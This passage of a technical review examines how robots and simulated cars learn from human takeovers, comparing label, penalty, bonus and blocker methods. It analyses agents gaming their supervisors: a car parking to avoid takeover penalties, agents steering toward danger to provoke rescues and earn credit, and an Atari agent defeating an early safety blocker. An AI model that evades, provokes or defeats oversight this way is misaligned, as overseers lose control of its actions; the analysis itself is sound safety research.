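An action's advantage measures how much better things went after it than expected. To estimate it, the researchers train a value function that predicts how many steps remain until the task is done. Suppose it predicts 400 remaining steps now and 380 after the robot has taken 50 more. The robot used 50 steps to make 20 steps of progress, so the advantage is −30. If the advantage is above a threshold, the training example includes the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, with this text as part of its input. When the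 robot is working, the software supplies the positive text to get the better kind of action.

The robot's own actions get the positive marker only if the value function's prediction supports it, but human corrections always get it. Training also omits the marker at random 30% of the time, so a correction serves sometimes as a plain label and sometimes as an example of a good action.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that marking every correction as positive makes sense if experts always correct well, but that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent corrections and that taking over disrupts the task. They rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own practice to improve speed and finer details. If an operator makes a clumsy correction, the method still marks it as positive.

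The published results don't show how much the corrections contributed. The espresso task used 429 episodes with corrections and 414 without. Drinks made per hour more than doubled after training on this data, but no comparison leaves out that task's corrections. With T-shirts and shorts, the robot folded about 50% more items per hour after training without any corrections. The policy was already nearly as fast as the operators, which made it hard to correct. In another experiment, the robot learned to stop folding shirts with the collar facing down. The main text describes this as learning without intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it, so it is unclear what the result shows.

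### What a label rewards

Much of what follows is inference from the form of the loss, since the experiments above weren't designed to study incentives.

The pure label loss is a sum over states already in the log, with no term for the number of future takeovers, so it doesn't reward the car for standing still to avoid takeovers or for driving badly to cause them. Takeovers should become rarer only as a side effect of better driving. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which the human share of the steps fell from round to round while the robots got better at their tasks.

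This argument doesn't cover everything in π∗0.6. The advantage of a robot's action depends on the next 50 steps, and a person may take over during those steps. A mistake that the person quickly repairs could therefore get a positive marker, though Amin and colleagues don't report that this happened.

The label loss also has no term for the agent's rejected action. This hardly matters when the policy is a single bell curve, because moving the center toward braking moves it away from (0.2, 0.5). But many robot policies can represent several separate options. Such a policy could put half its probability on the person's action and keep the other half on the old one. Its loss would be only 0.69 higher than if it had dropped the old action, and it would still speed up toward the van half the time.

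A label can also be correct but late, as with Luo and colleagues' safety driver, who brakes just before a crash. A car that copied the twelve human steps perfectly could still drift at step 40 and swerve back at step 48. The supervisor might then stop intervening because the car recovers on its own, and the car would get no more labels to correct the drift.

The late-braking case is hypothetical, but Luo and colleagues measured the effect of poor corrections and found that they can apparently be worse than no corrections. They trained HG-DAgger with simulated experts of different skill, with scores scaled so that a reference expert gets 100. In a task where a robot hand rotates a pen, HG-DAgger scored 73 with an expert at about 90, 60 with one at about 40, and 29 with one at about 10. Plain cloning without corrections scored 54. In two simulated locomotion tasks, corrections from the weakest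 expert also left the policy well below plain cloning.

Even good corrections can conflict. Suppose the van is in the middle of a wide road, and the supervisor steers left around it (−0.5) in half of the takeovers and right (+0.5) in the other half. The steering value with the lowest squared error is 0, which takes the car straight into the van. A policy that can represent both options avoids this average, but it may still switch between them from one step to the next. This risk is realistic because there is evidence that people's corrections often follow a different strategy from the robot's. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore keep a label term but give it a weight of only about 0.1, next to a reinforcement-learning objective that can favor a different strategy.

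## Using the takeover as a penalty

With a penalty, the agent loses points each time a person takes over, so it learns to avoid whatever leads to a takeover. This method uses the fact that the person stepped in, whereas a label teaches the agent what the person did during the takeover.

The simplest version is RLIF, the method that Luo and colleagues developed. The name stands for "reinforcement learning from intervention feedback". An engineer using it repeats three steps:

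1. The agent acts, and the person takes over whenever they want to.
2. The computer stores every step, whoever was in control. The last step before each takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent on all the steps collected so far.

RLIF has no reward for doing the task. Its training data include the person's actions and those of earlier versions of the agent, so its third step requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose. Luo and colleagues used an existing off-policy algorithm as it was. They changed only the rewards in the data and gave the algorithm a few demonstrations to start from, also with rewards of 0.

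### How the penalty reaches the real mistake

In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.95, the −1 at step 47 shrinks to about −0.70 at step 40, where the agent made its mistake. This can seem backwards, because the mistake gets a smaller penalty than the action at step 47, which may have been harmless. The agent may even have begun to steer back by then.

The policy chooses among the actions available in one state, so it never has to choose between step 47 and step 40. By step 47, the car may be so close to the van that the person will take over whatever the agent does. All its actions then have a value near −1, and the penalty does little to distinguish them. At step 40, drifting to the right is worth −0.70, while keeping straight leads to no takeover and is worth 0, so the car learns to stay in its lane.

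The log also has to contain drives in which the agent kept straight, or the good driving before step 40 will get a low value too. A higher discount factor passes more of the penalty back to both the mistake and the good driving before it. Luo and colleagues used 0.99 in their experiments, which would give step 40 a value of −0.93 and the good driving at step 30 a value of −0.84. Slow-building mistakes then get nearly the full penalty, but the agent needs more data to learn which steps did no harm.

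### What the theory guarantees

Luo and colleagues prove a bound on how far RLIF can fall short of the best possible policy. They treat judging and driving as separate skills. In their model, the person steps in with a high probability, β, if their own action would be better than the agent's by more than a tolerance, δ. Otherwise they step in with the low probability 1 − β. The bound is:

shortfall of the learned policy ≤ the smaller of the judge's and the driver's shortfall + δε ÷ (1 − γ)

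A shortfall is the total discounted reward lost compared with the best policy. The judge's shortfall belongs to the policy the person has in mind when deciding whether to step in, and the driver's shortfall belongs to the policy they use once in control. ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with them, in the states it visits itself. (It is the larger of its two disagreement rates, one with the judge and one with the driver.)

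Suppose γ is 0.99 and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so a policy can earn at most 100 points. Acting on the person's judgment would lose 5 points, and driving as they do would lose 30. If δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.2, the last term is 1, so the learned policy loses at most 6 points, and the person's poor driving doesn't affect that bound.

The bound depends on several assumptions about when the person intervenes:

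- They are more likely than not to step in when the agent's action is worse than theirs by more than δ, and less likely than not to do so otherwise.
- They would not step in against their own driving, or against the policy they use as a standard.
- They judge each action by itself, without considering the recent history.

The result also assumes that training finds a policy that minimizes takeovers. The assumption about single actions is doubtful, given the evidence that people react to stalled progress over several steps.

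A supervisor who judges single actions may also let an agent wait forever. Suppose the only reward comes at the end of the task. With γ = 0.99, waiting one step reduces the value of the situation by just 1%. A supervisor who tolerates a loss of 3% per action, a setting Luo and colleagues suggest for simulated supervisors, would have no reason to step in. The bound still holds, but the small losses add up until its last term is larger than everything the agent had to lose, so it no longer guarantees anything.

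### Results on real and simulated robots

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a robot arm that used two cameras and received ten commands a second. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds. An operator supervising the arm could take over by touching a 3D mouse. The training data began with five imperfect demonstrations.

In one task, the arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes including resets and computation. In the other, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials after seven rounds. The first result doesn't show that the robot never fails, because a robot with a true success rate of 86% would still succeed in all 20 trials about 5% of the time.

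The arm didn't learn to stay idle to avoid takeovers, probably in part because the operator stepped in whenever the policy seemed to be performing poorly, which would include doing nothing. The short attempts and the demonstrations probably helped too.

The simulated experiments show how much RLIF depends on well-timed takeovers. In one, a two-legged robot learned to walk under a supervisor whose own walking scored about 20 on a scale where a reference expert gets 100. When the supervisor was good at judging when to step in, the robot scored 103. With worse judgment, the score fell to 67 and then to 34. When the takeovers were random, the robot scored 19, about the same as the supervisor.

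### Why penalize only the onset

RLIF penalizes a takeover once, however long it lasts. Wu, Huang and colleagues also penalize each takeover once in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, but they apply the penalty to the first human-controlled step and add it to a reward for the task. In their simulated driving tasks, the car gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 each for a collision and the start of a takeover.

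They reason that the onset marks a state the agent should have avoided, whereas the states after it result from the person's driving and shouldn't count as bad. In the running example, a one-point penalty for every human-controlled step would bring the takeover's total penalty to 12 points instead of one. The backups would spread those points over the agent's earlier steps, and the same mistake would look worse if a careful person kept control for longer.

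The log entry for step 48 contains the human's action, so penalizing that step lowers the Q-value of braking and steering left, which was the right thing to do. Backups carry the penalty to step 47, where the agent was driving. But at step 48, the agent's rejected action can have a higher Q-value than the human's simply because the log has no result for it. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by training the policy to copy the person on human-controlled steps instead of using the Q-values there.

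They also offer a proof that the penalty doesn't change which policy is best if the person always steps in before the system reaches an unacceptable state and judges states consistently. They concede that this is hard to achieve, because judgment varies between people and with a person's mental and physical condition.

The proof looks incomplete. It relies on a known result about potential-based shaping, which adjusts rewards so that an agent that loses points on entering a bad state regains them on leaving, but an agent never regains the points it loses to an intervention penalty. The conclusion does hold in the simpler case where the best driving never causes a takeover, because the penalty then takes points only from worse driving and can't make it the best.

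*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for dexterous robot manipulation, spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover begins, with the largest share on the last one. Earlier steps receive less because it is less certain that they contributed to the takeover. The method also penalizes only the first few takeovers in each episode, so that penalties don't outweigh the reward for success. This could weaken the agent's incentive to avoid later takeovers in the same episode, since they carry no penalty.

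### The car that never set off

The best-known failure of the penalty comes from Li and colleagues, whose method is called HACO. It trains a simulated car to do three things at once:

- choose actions with a high proxy value, a learned score that ranks the person's actions above the agent's rejected ones;
- keep its actions varied, so that it explores;
- keep the expected future cost of takeovers low.

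In one experiment, the researchers charged a constant cost of 1 at the onset of each takeover. The trained car stayed at its starting point and reached its destination in 0% of the test episodes. The finished version of HACO, which differed only in how it calculated the cost, reached it in 83%. (Removing the cost altogether caused a different failure, in which the car drove straight for the edge of the road.)

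Even though the constant-cost car didn't drive, it still averaged 0.42 safety violations per episode, which in this simulator mostly means collisions. Perhaps other vehicles ran into it.

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) report the same behavior in *HAIM-DRL*, which extends HACO with a second cost for disturbing the traffic behind the car. When they replaced their usual takeover cost with a constant 1, the car stayed at its starting point. They say it made no movements during testing, but they list a success rate of 2%, so it must have moved in at least a few episodes.

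These two reports provide less evidence than two reports normally would. Both teams trained the car with a constant penalty only once, with one person supervising, and both used the same simulator, MetaDrive. The second method is also built on the first. In three matching experiments that changed or removed part of the method, the two teams got almost the same results. The reports show that a constant penalty can produce a stationary car, but not how often it does.

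### Scaling the cost by disagreement

HACO's remedy is to make the cost depend on how different the two actions were. At the onset, the agent pays:

cost = 1 − cosine similarity of the agent's action and the human's action

The cosine similarity compares the directions of two actions. It is the sum of the product of their steering values and the product of their acceleration values, divided by the product of the actions' lengths. The similarity is 1 when the actions point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the cost ranges from 0 to 2.

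In the running example, the agent proposes (0.2, 0.5) and the person applies (−0.5, −0.5). The sum of the products is −0.35 and the product of the lengths is 0.38, so the similarity is −0.92 and the penalty is about 1.92. Suppose instead that by step 48 the agent has detected the van and proposes (−0.4, −0.3), but the person still takes over and applies the same action as before. The similarity is then 0.99 and the penalty is about 0.01. A constant penalty would be 1 in both cases.

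Li and colleagues attribute the stationary car to this difference. Because people take time to react, a takeover can begin when the agent is already doing the right thing. A constant cost then penalizes a correct action. If this happens often enough, the agent can't learn to drive correctly. The cosine cost nearly removes the penalty in these cases.

The formula ignores how strong an action is, so an agent that brakes and steers left only very slightly, with the action (−0.05, −0.05), gets no penalty even though it would still hit the van. It also depends on the person's action being right. If the person swerves the wrong way, an agent that did the opposite gets the largest penalty.

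The results also depend on how the person supervises. Li and colleagues had the person intervene less often and drive for longer each time, which made the penalties rarer. The success rate fell from 83% to about 40%, again in a single run.

Even after training, the HACO car tended to drive slowly and often yielded at intersections. Li and colleagues attribute this to the supervisors, who usually rescued the car by slowing it down. Huang and colleagues plotted one episode in which the HACO car stopped completely three times, while their own car stopped once, at a roundabout. They chose the episode as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such stops were.

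### Why doing nothing can be optimal

Mistimed takeovers may not be the whole explanation, because staying still can be a sensible response to the penalty even if every takeover is perfectly timed. When takeovers are the only source of reward or punishment, the best possible score is 0. A car that drives perfectly gets 0, and so does a parked car if the supervisor only steps in to prevent accidents. A car that is still learning sometimes makes mistakes, so driving gets it a negative score, which is worse than parking.

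Reducing the penalty doesn't help here. A penalty of 0.1 instead of 1 divides every score by ten, so parking still scores higher than imperfect driving. The size of the penalty only matters if the objective also includes other rewards or penalties. Some methods that include other rewards adjust the size of the takeover penalty during training.

The takeover penalty isn't the only influence on HACO's agent, since the proxy value gives it another reason to imitate the person and move. But Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, found the same kind of evasion in a different simulator, with no human reaction time involved. The task was to land a small spacecraft, and a simulated supervisor pressed an emergency stop if the craft was descending too fast near the ground. Trained with RLIF, the craft learned to avoid takeovers by staying away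 from the ground.

This suggests that evasion can occur without late takeovers, though late takeovers can still hurt performance. In another experiment, RLIF did worse when Pronovost and colleagues added a delay between the mistake and the stop. HACO's results fit either explanation, because the cosine cost removes the penalty for mistimed takeovers but also lowers the penalty for driving relative to parking. Neither driving study compared well-timed and badly timed takeovers under a constant cost, so they can't show which effect mattered more.

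Pronovost and colleagues describe the general problem geometrically, representing each policy as a point defined by how often it takes each action in each state. The policies with the fewest takeovers form one face of a many-sided shape, and the penalty scores them all equally. How much this matters depends on when the supervisor steps in. If they do so whenever the agent takes any action other than the best one, the face shrinks to a single point, the best policy. If they object to only one action in one state, the face is very large and includes many policies that never do the task.

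The researchers call a supervisor's interventions informative if all the policies on the face do the task about equally well. In their experiments, RLIF did well with informative interventions and badly with less informative ones.

### Supervisors who also object to stalling

A supervisor can make interventions more informative by taking over when the agent stops making progress, as participants tended to do in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. A parked car then also causes takeovers and scores below 0, and only policies that keep making acceptable progress can reach the maximum score.

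Li and colleagues mention stepping in to correct "trivial behaviors" as one use of their method. But they say that in their experiment, the person took over when a dangerous situation was about to happen. If the person left a stationary car alone, the car could avoid the penalty by parking.

Even when parking is no longer the best policy, the agent may not learn to drive, because it compares parking with its own current, imperfect driving. Suppose driving carries a 1% chance of a takeover at each step, or one every ten seconds on average. Suppose also that a patient supervisor takes over after the car has stood still for 50 steps, or five seconds, and then hands back control at once. The table gives the total discounted score for each kind of behavior, with a penalty of 1 per takeover.

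| Behavior | Score with γ = 0.95 | Score with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without mistakes | 0 | 0 |
| Driving with a 1% chance of a takeover per step | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Parking, if the supervisor never objects | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, if the supervisor steps in every 5 seconds | −0.08 | −1.53 |

In this example, parking causes twice as many takeovers as driving. With a discount factor of 0.95, parking still scores better, because its first penalty is 50 steps away and discounting removes 92% of its weight. With 0.99, driving scores better. An engineer who relies on the supervisor to prevent stalling therefore needs either to choose a discount factor high enough that the penalty still matters after the supervisor's usual wait, or to ask the supervisor to step in sooner.

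### Giving the agent a reason to move

Another solution is to reward the task as well. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, a car has to turn left across traffic. At every step, it loses points equal to the difference between its speed and a target of 5 meters per second. A stationary car loses 5 points per step, so in two steps it loses as many points as it would for a takeover. Adding a task reward gives up one of RLIF's main advantages, which is that nobody has to write a formula for good behavior.

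Pronovost and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need such a formula, called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). It starts from a prior policy, for example one that has learned from demonstrations, and charges the agent for two things at each step:

cost per step = chance of a takeover + ω × distance from the prior policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The weight ω sets how much this distance counts. If the agent always chooses the same action in a state, the distance is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prior policy gives to that action.

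Suppose the car can only drive on or stay put, and on a clear road the prior policy drives on with a probability of 99%. With ω = 0.01, staying put incurs a penalty of about 0.046 per step. Driving on incurs almost no penalty for its distance from the prior policy, plus 0.01 for the 1% chance of a takeover. Driving on now has the smaller total penalty, even if the supervisor never objects to a parked car.

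RIFT learned to land the spacecraft under the same supervisor that had led RLIF to avoid the ground. It also did better than RLIF in two simulated walking and running tasks, and it tolerated delayed interventions. Its results were nearly the same across at least a tenfold range of ω.

RIFT needs a prior policy that already has some skill at the task. If the prior policy chooses all actions with equal probability, RIFT is equivalent to RLIF. In one test, the prior policy had learned only from takeovers and succeeded nearly 50% of the time. RIFT barely changed that success rate. The supervisors in these experiments were all simulated and could only press an emergency stop, so the experiments don't show how well RIFT works with people who take the controls.

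## Giving credit for human-controlled steps

The penalty treats a takeover as bad. An engineer could also treat the human-controlled steps as good, since a person usually drives better than a half-trained car. The most direct way is to add a reward of +1 for each step the person controls and 0 for every other step.

Giving a reward of 1 for each human-controlled step makes a permanent takeover score higher than faultless driving. With a discount factor of 0.95, a person who takes over and never hands back control produces a total of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20. A car that drives faultlessly by itself never causes a takeover, so it gets 0.

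In the running example, the person drives for only twelve steps. The rewards from those steps are worth 9.2 at step 48. If the backups follow the drive as logged, step 47 gets a value of 8.7 and the mistake at step 40 gets 6.1. Staying in the lane at step 40 would have been worth 0, so the agent learns to provoke takeovers by drifting towards the van.

Adding a penalty of 1 at step 47, as RLIF does, only lowers the value there from 8.7 to 7.7. The engineer could shrink the credit to 0.1 per step, and the penalty would outweigh the credit for this takeover. But the credit for a takeover of 15 steps or more would still exceed the penalty, and the person decides how long to keep control.

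### Rewarding the person's actions

Peng and colleagues considered a reward of this kind before settling on their own method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP). The natural version gives +1 to the human's action and −1 to the agent's action that the human overrode. Only the +1 can be used, because a backup needs the state that followed an action, and the log has no such state for the overridden action.

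In a preliminary experiment with this reward, the policy learned nothing, however much the person helped. The researchers attribute this to the agent always behaving badly so that the person always takes control, which earns +1 at every step. They give no figures, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself, but their explanation fits the arithmetic above. PVP instead sets target Q-values for both actions directly.

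### Provocation without a bonus

A robot or car can learn to provoke takeovers even without an explicit reward for them. HACO's proxy value contains no rewards, but it assigns higher values to the human's actions, and backups spread those values to other steps. HACO's takeover cost normally works against this. When Li and colleagues removed that cost, the trained car drove straight towards the edge of the road and reached its destination in 0% of test episodes.

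That result came from a single training run. Huang and colleagues saw the same behavior in their extension of HACO, with a 2% success rate, but their results again match HACO's too closely to add much as a replication.

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021), which describes an earlier method by the HACO group, provides better evidence. The researchers used a trained driving program as the supervisor, which let them repeat each experiment five times. The program took over whenever it assigned too low a probability to the agent's action. Whether the agent or the program was driving, the agent earned an ordinary driving reward for progress along the road, plus 20 points for arriving, with no bonus for takeovers.

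The full method, called EGPO, also limits how often takeovers happen, and its cars succeeded in 85% of test episodes. Without the limit, takeovers became extremely frequent during training, and the trained cars drove straight for the edge of the road. They succeeded in 0% of test episodes in all five runs, and their average total driving reward per episode was about a tenth of the full method's.

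So an engineer can get this failure from a sensible task reward, simply by counting the reward that the supervisor earned.

### The person is missing from the test

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the learned value, which describes the mixture of human and agent that drove during training, whereas the agent drives alone in the test. In the running example, heading for the van is fairly harmless when the person steers the car back into its lane, but leads to a crash when the car drives alone.

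A task reward doesn't correct this. If the person always gets the car to its destination in the end, the agent earns the reward for arriving whether it drives well or badly. If the person also drives faster than the agent, an earlier takeover gives a higher discounted reward, so the agent gains from a takeover even though nobody intended to reward one.

It's less clear that the cars in these experiments were provoking takeovers in the strict sense. If someone always steps in before the car leaves the road, the log contains no example of that happening. Steering towards the edge then looks no worse than following the lane, so the agent could end up doing it without gaining anything from the takeover. In EGPO's case, a car that only learned to accelerate, and left the steering to its supervisor, would also drive off at the first bend. Li and colleagues and the EGPO team both describe the agent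 as exploiting its supervisor, but their experiments don't rule out this simpler explanation, and the car depends on being rescued either way.

### Credit for mistakes that someone else repaired

A milder form of the problem affects robots that do learn their tasks. Many robot systems give a single reward at the end of a successful attempt. Suppose the car in the running example gets a reward of 1 for arriving at step 99, and the discount factor is 0.99. Because the person rescued the car and it still arrived, backups along the logged drive give the mistake at step 40 a value of 0.55. A correct action at step 40 would get the same value if the car arrived at the same time.

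Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that these inflated values lead the policy to repeat its mistakes and slow down its training. Their method, PACT, first trains a model on demonstrations to estimate how far the task has progressed. It uses the model to find the stretch before a takeover in which progress went backwards. It then lowers the backup targets in that stretch by up to:

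correction = the larger of 0 and (Q-value of agent's action − Q-value of human's action)

Both Q-values are estimated for the state at the takeover. If they are 0.6 for the agent's action and 0.4 for the human's, the correction is 0.2. PACT applies the full correction at the end of the bad stretch and less to earlier steps, where the link to the takeover is weaker. But if the human's action already has the higher Q-value, the correction is 0, and the mistake at step 40 keeps its inflated value.

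On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, an established method that learns from takeovers and task rewards without such a correction. Humans controlled 32.3% of steps with PACT and 47.1% with HIL-SERL. PACT also pulls the policy directly towards the human's actions, so this comparison doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

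*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. It trains its estimate of whether an attempt will succeed by applying the outcome only to steps that the agent took after the last takeover. In the running example, steps 60 to 99 count as part of a success and everything earlier gets no label. This avoids crediting the drift, and it avoids blaming the person's correction if the attempt later fails. The drawback is that the good driving from step 0 to step 39 gets no label either.

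Their method did better on three two-armed tasks than a baseline without this rule, but the baseline also weighted the training data differently. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, pushing the values of up to ten agent steps before each takeover below the value of a reference action learned from successful human control. In the running example, that would cover steps 38 to 47, which include the whole drift and two steps of good driving.

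### A bonus that doesn't flow back

Despite these failures, Teegavarapu and colleagues deliberately add a small bonus for human control in Q-OIL, the training method they based on their study of supervisors. They reason that even clumsy corrections point towards useful behavior more often than random exploration does. The bonus makes the robot try what the person did without forcing it to copy them.

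To keep the bonus from causing provocation, Q-OIL trains two critics, which are neural networks that estimate Q-values. The task critic learns only from the task reward:

task value(s, a) ← task reward + γ × task value(s′, a′)

The optimistic critic adds the bonus on human-controlled steps, but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

optimistic value(s, a) ← task reward + bonus + γ × task value(s′, a′)

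The policy learns to choose actions with a high optimistic value. A human-controlled step therefore gets its own bonus, but no step gets credit for a bonus that comes later.

The table uses a two-step version of the running example to compare Q-OIL with a single critic that receives the bonus and uses its own estimates of the future. Suppose the bonus is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.99, the person controls only step 48, and the rest of the drive is worth 0.50 in task reward. At step 47 the agent can keep drifting, which makes the person take over, or steer back by itself, which is worth 0.55 because the car loses less time.

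| Step and action | Task critic | Optimistic critic | Single critic with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 48: the person steers back | 0.495 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Step 47: the agent keeps drifting | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.589 |
| Step 47: the agent steers back | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

At step 48, both versions give the person's action its bonus. At step 47, the single critic passes nearly all of that bonus back to the drifting action, so drifting scores higher than steering back (0.589 against 0.550). With two critics, drifting stays at 0.490 and the agent learns to steer back.

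The gap widens the longer the person drives, because a single critic adds up the bonuses. With Q-OIL's default bonus of 0.025, a hundred steps of human control would be worth about 1.6, more than a reward of 1 for finishing the task. With two critics, the bonus can never raise a Q-value by more than 0.025. Even so, about 50 steps from success, the policy would prefer the person's action unless another action finished the task at least four or five steps sooner.

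### How large the bonus can be

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 on simulated robot-arm tasks, with a simulated supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled. Q-OIL's success rate was stable across this range, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew and failed at the high end.

The sums above suggest why the size of the bonus matters so much for a single critic. A hundred human-controlled steps are worth about 0.6 with a bonus of 0.01, so finishing the task is still worth more, but they are worth about 32 with a bonus of 0.5.

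The researchers also built a small example in which an agent has to cross a 20-by-20 grid while an imperfect expert steps in. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck before reaching the goal. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal and the policy reached it. Both experiments measured whether the agent did the task, not how many takeovers it caused, so they show that a leaking bonus does harm but not that it makes the agent provoke takeovers.

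Two tasks with a real two-armed robot provide more direct evidence on takeovers. The researchers compared Q-OIL with the same kind of training without a bonus. When the robot put a bottle into a backpack pocket, people controlled 18.1% of the training steps with the bonus and 25.2% without it. When it poured coffee beans, they controlled 10.7% with the bonus and 23.8% without it. These look like single training runs, but if the bonus had been teaching the robot to provoke takeovers, people should have controlled a larger share of the steps with the bonus than without it.

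Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the bonus to fade without any adjustment, because human-controlled steps make up less and less of the data as the robot improves. They argue that it leaves no lasting bias in the limit, but in practice training can end far from that limit. When training on the backpack task ended, nearly a fifth of all the training steps still carried the bonus.

The separation is also less strict than the equations suggest, because a neural network gives similar values to similar inputs. Some of the bonus will spread from step 48 to step 47, where the car is in almost the same position. This is probably harmless in the running example. The bonus is for braking and steering left, so whatever spreads should mostly favor the same actions at step 47, which would help the car.

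Q-OIL doesn't credit earlier mistakes with the bonus, but it still credits them with the task reward. In the table, drifting at step 47 has a task value of 0.490 only because a person got the car back into its lane at step 48. That value is fair if the agent has learned to make the correction itself. It is too high if the agent still needs the person, and a second critic doesn't lower it.

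## Using the takeover as a constraint

A penalty makes takeovers costly, but a large enough reward elsewhere can still outweigh it. A constraint should rule something out whatever the reward. In work on takeovers, the word covers three quite different things:

- A blocker replaces unacceptable actions while the machine is running.
- A boundary separates behavior the person accepted from behavior that led to a takeover, and the agent learns to stay on the accepted side.
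- A takeover limit sets how many takeovers the agent may cause per episode, on average.

In the running example, a blocker would stop the car from executing a command to drift towards the van. A boundary would put steps 40 to 47 on its wrong side. A limit would only count one takeover for the drive.

### Blocking actions at run time

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested blocking on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a researcher watched a slowed-down game, stopped any action that would have been catastrophic and substituted a safe one. The agent then received a penalty in place of its normal reward. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate the researcher's decisions and replaced the researcher for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

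The method therefore combines a constraint, which blocks the action, with a penalty, which discourages the agent from proposing it again.

| Game | What the researchers treated as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
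| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they still learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well. In Road Runner, an agent eventually learned to defeat an early version of the Blocker. The result in the table comes from a later version.

How long a person must supervise the agent depends on how often it tries something catastrophic. In Pong, the person needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed about 120 examples, so the total was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would have taken 110 days.

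Recent robot systems also hand supervision to a program. In *UniIntervene++*, a learned intervention agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control, while a person can still override it as a last resort. An earlier system, *UniIntervene*, raised average success by 8.6% on five tasks with a real robot arm and cut human interventions by 57%, compared with HIL-SERL. The 57% reduction covers only human interventions, so it doesn't show how often the program stepped in.

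The blocking rule also limits what the agent can learn. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) compares two rules in a driving simulator, with a trained program as the supervisor. The car kept following the vehicle in front when the supervisor overrode any action that differed from its own, but learned to overtake when the supervisor overrode only actions with a lower estimated value than its own.

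### Taking the blocker away

A blocker can keep an agent safe without teaching it to avoid catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues checked this by counting how often the trained Pong agent still attempted one. It did so about 0.012 times per episode, or about once every 80 episodes, and each attempt would have succeeded without the Blocker.

The attempts stopped completely when the researchers froze the policy and made it always choose its most probable action. The attempts continued when the agent kept training, whether or not it chose its actions at random. The researchers conclude that the agent kept forgetting and relearning a penalty it rarely received. An engineer who wants to remove a blocker should therefore first stop training and then count the attempts.

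Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a blocker with its later removal in mind. Their method, SAILR, needs a backup policy that is reasonably safe, such as braking to a stop. It blocks an action a in state s if:

risk(s, a) − risk(s, backup action) > η

The risk is the estimated chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the backup policy takes over after this one action, with later dangers counting for less. The tolerance η is a small number, such as 0.02. If drifting right at step 40 carries a risk of 0.06 and braking a risk of 0.01, the difference of 0.05 exceeds η, so the car brakes.

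Comparing the two risks has an advantage over a fixed cap on risk when the car is already in a state where the backup policy can't help. Every action then has about the same high risk, so a cap would block them all, whereas SAILR lets the agent try something.

After an action is blocked, the backup policy takes over the driving, but the training data exclude what it does. The agent's episode ends at the blocked action with a reward of −1. The agent therefore gets no credit for what the backup policy achieves, which removes the incentive to provoke takeovers.

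Wagener and colleagues prove that the trained agent stays nearly as safe as the backup policy when it runs alone. If the risk estimates are never too optimistic, the guarantee is roughly:

agent's risk ≤ backup policy's risk + η ÷ (1 − γ) + ε

Here ε is the gap between the agent's score in training and the best possible score. If the backup policy's risk is 1%, η is 0 and ε is 0.02, the agent's risk is at most 3%. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1 per step, scores can reach 100, so getting within 0.02 of the best one is demanding. The tolerance η also has to be tiny, because even 0.001 adds ten percentage points to the bound.

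The design also requires every state with a blocked action to have at least one permitted action. Otherwise the agent may learn to enter a state where the rule blocks every action, because the rewards on the way there outweigh the final −1.

One of their experiments seems to show this failure. A simulated running robot had to keep one part of its body within a height range. A simple blocker, which predicted the height after the next action, prevented every violation during training. But the robot was consistently unsafe without the blocker, and the researchers think the blocker's rule had probably left some states with no permitted action. Blockers that planned several steps ahead produced robots that were safe without a blocker.

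All the blockers in these experiments were programs. A human supervisor doesn't supply risk estimates, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to human takeovers, but the same failure could occur. If a driver takes over at step 48 whatever the car does at that step, the agent needs to learn to avoid reaching that state through its earlier actions.

### Learning where the boundary lies

A blocker needs someone or something to enforce it. The alternative is to work out from the log what the person finds acceptable and build that into the policy. Expert Intervention Learning, the method of Spencer and colleagues, does this with three bounds on the cost score Q, where lower is better:

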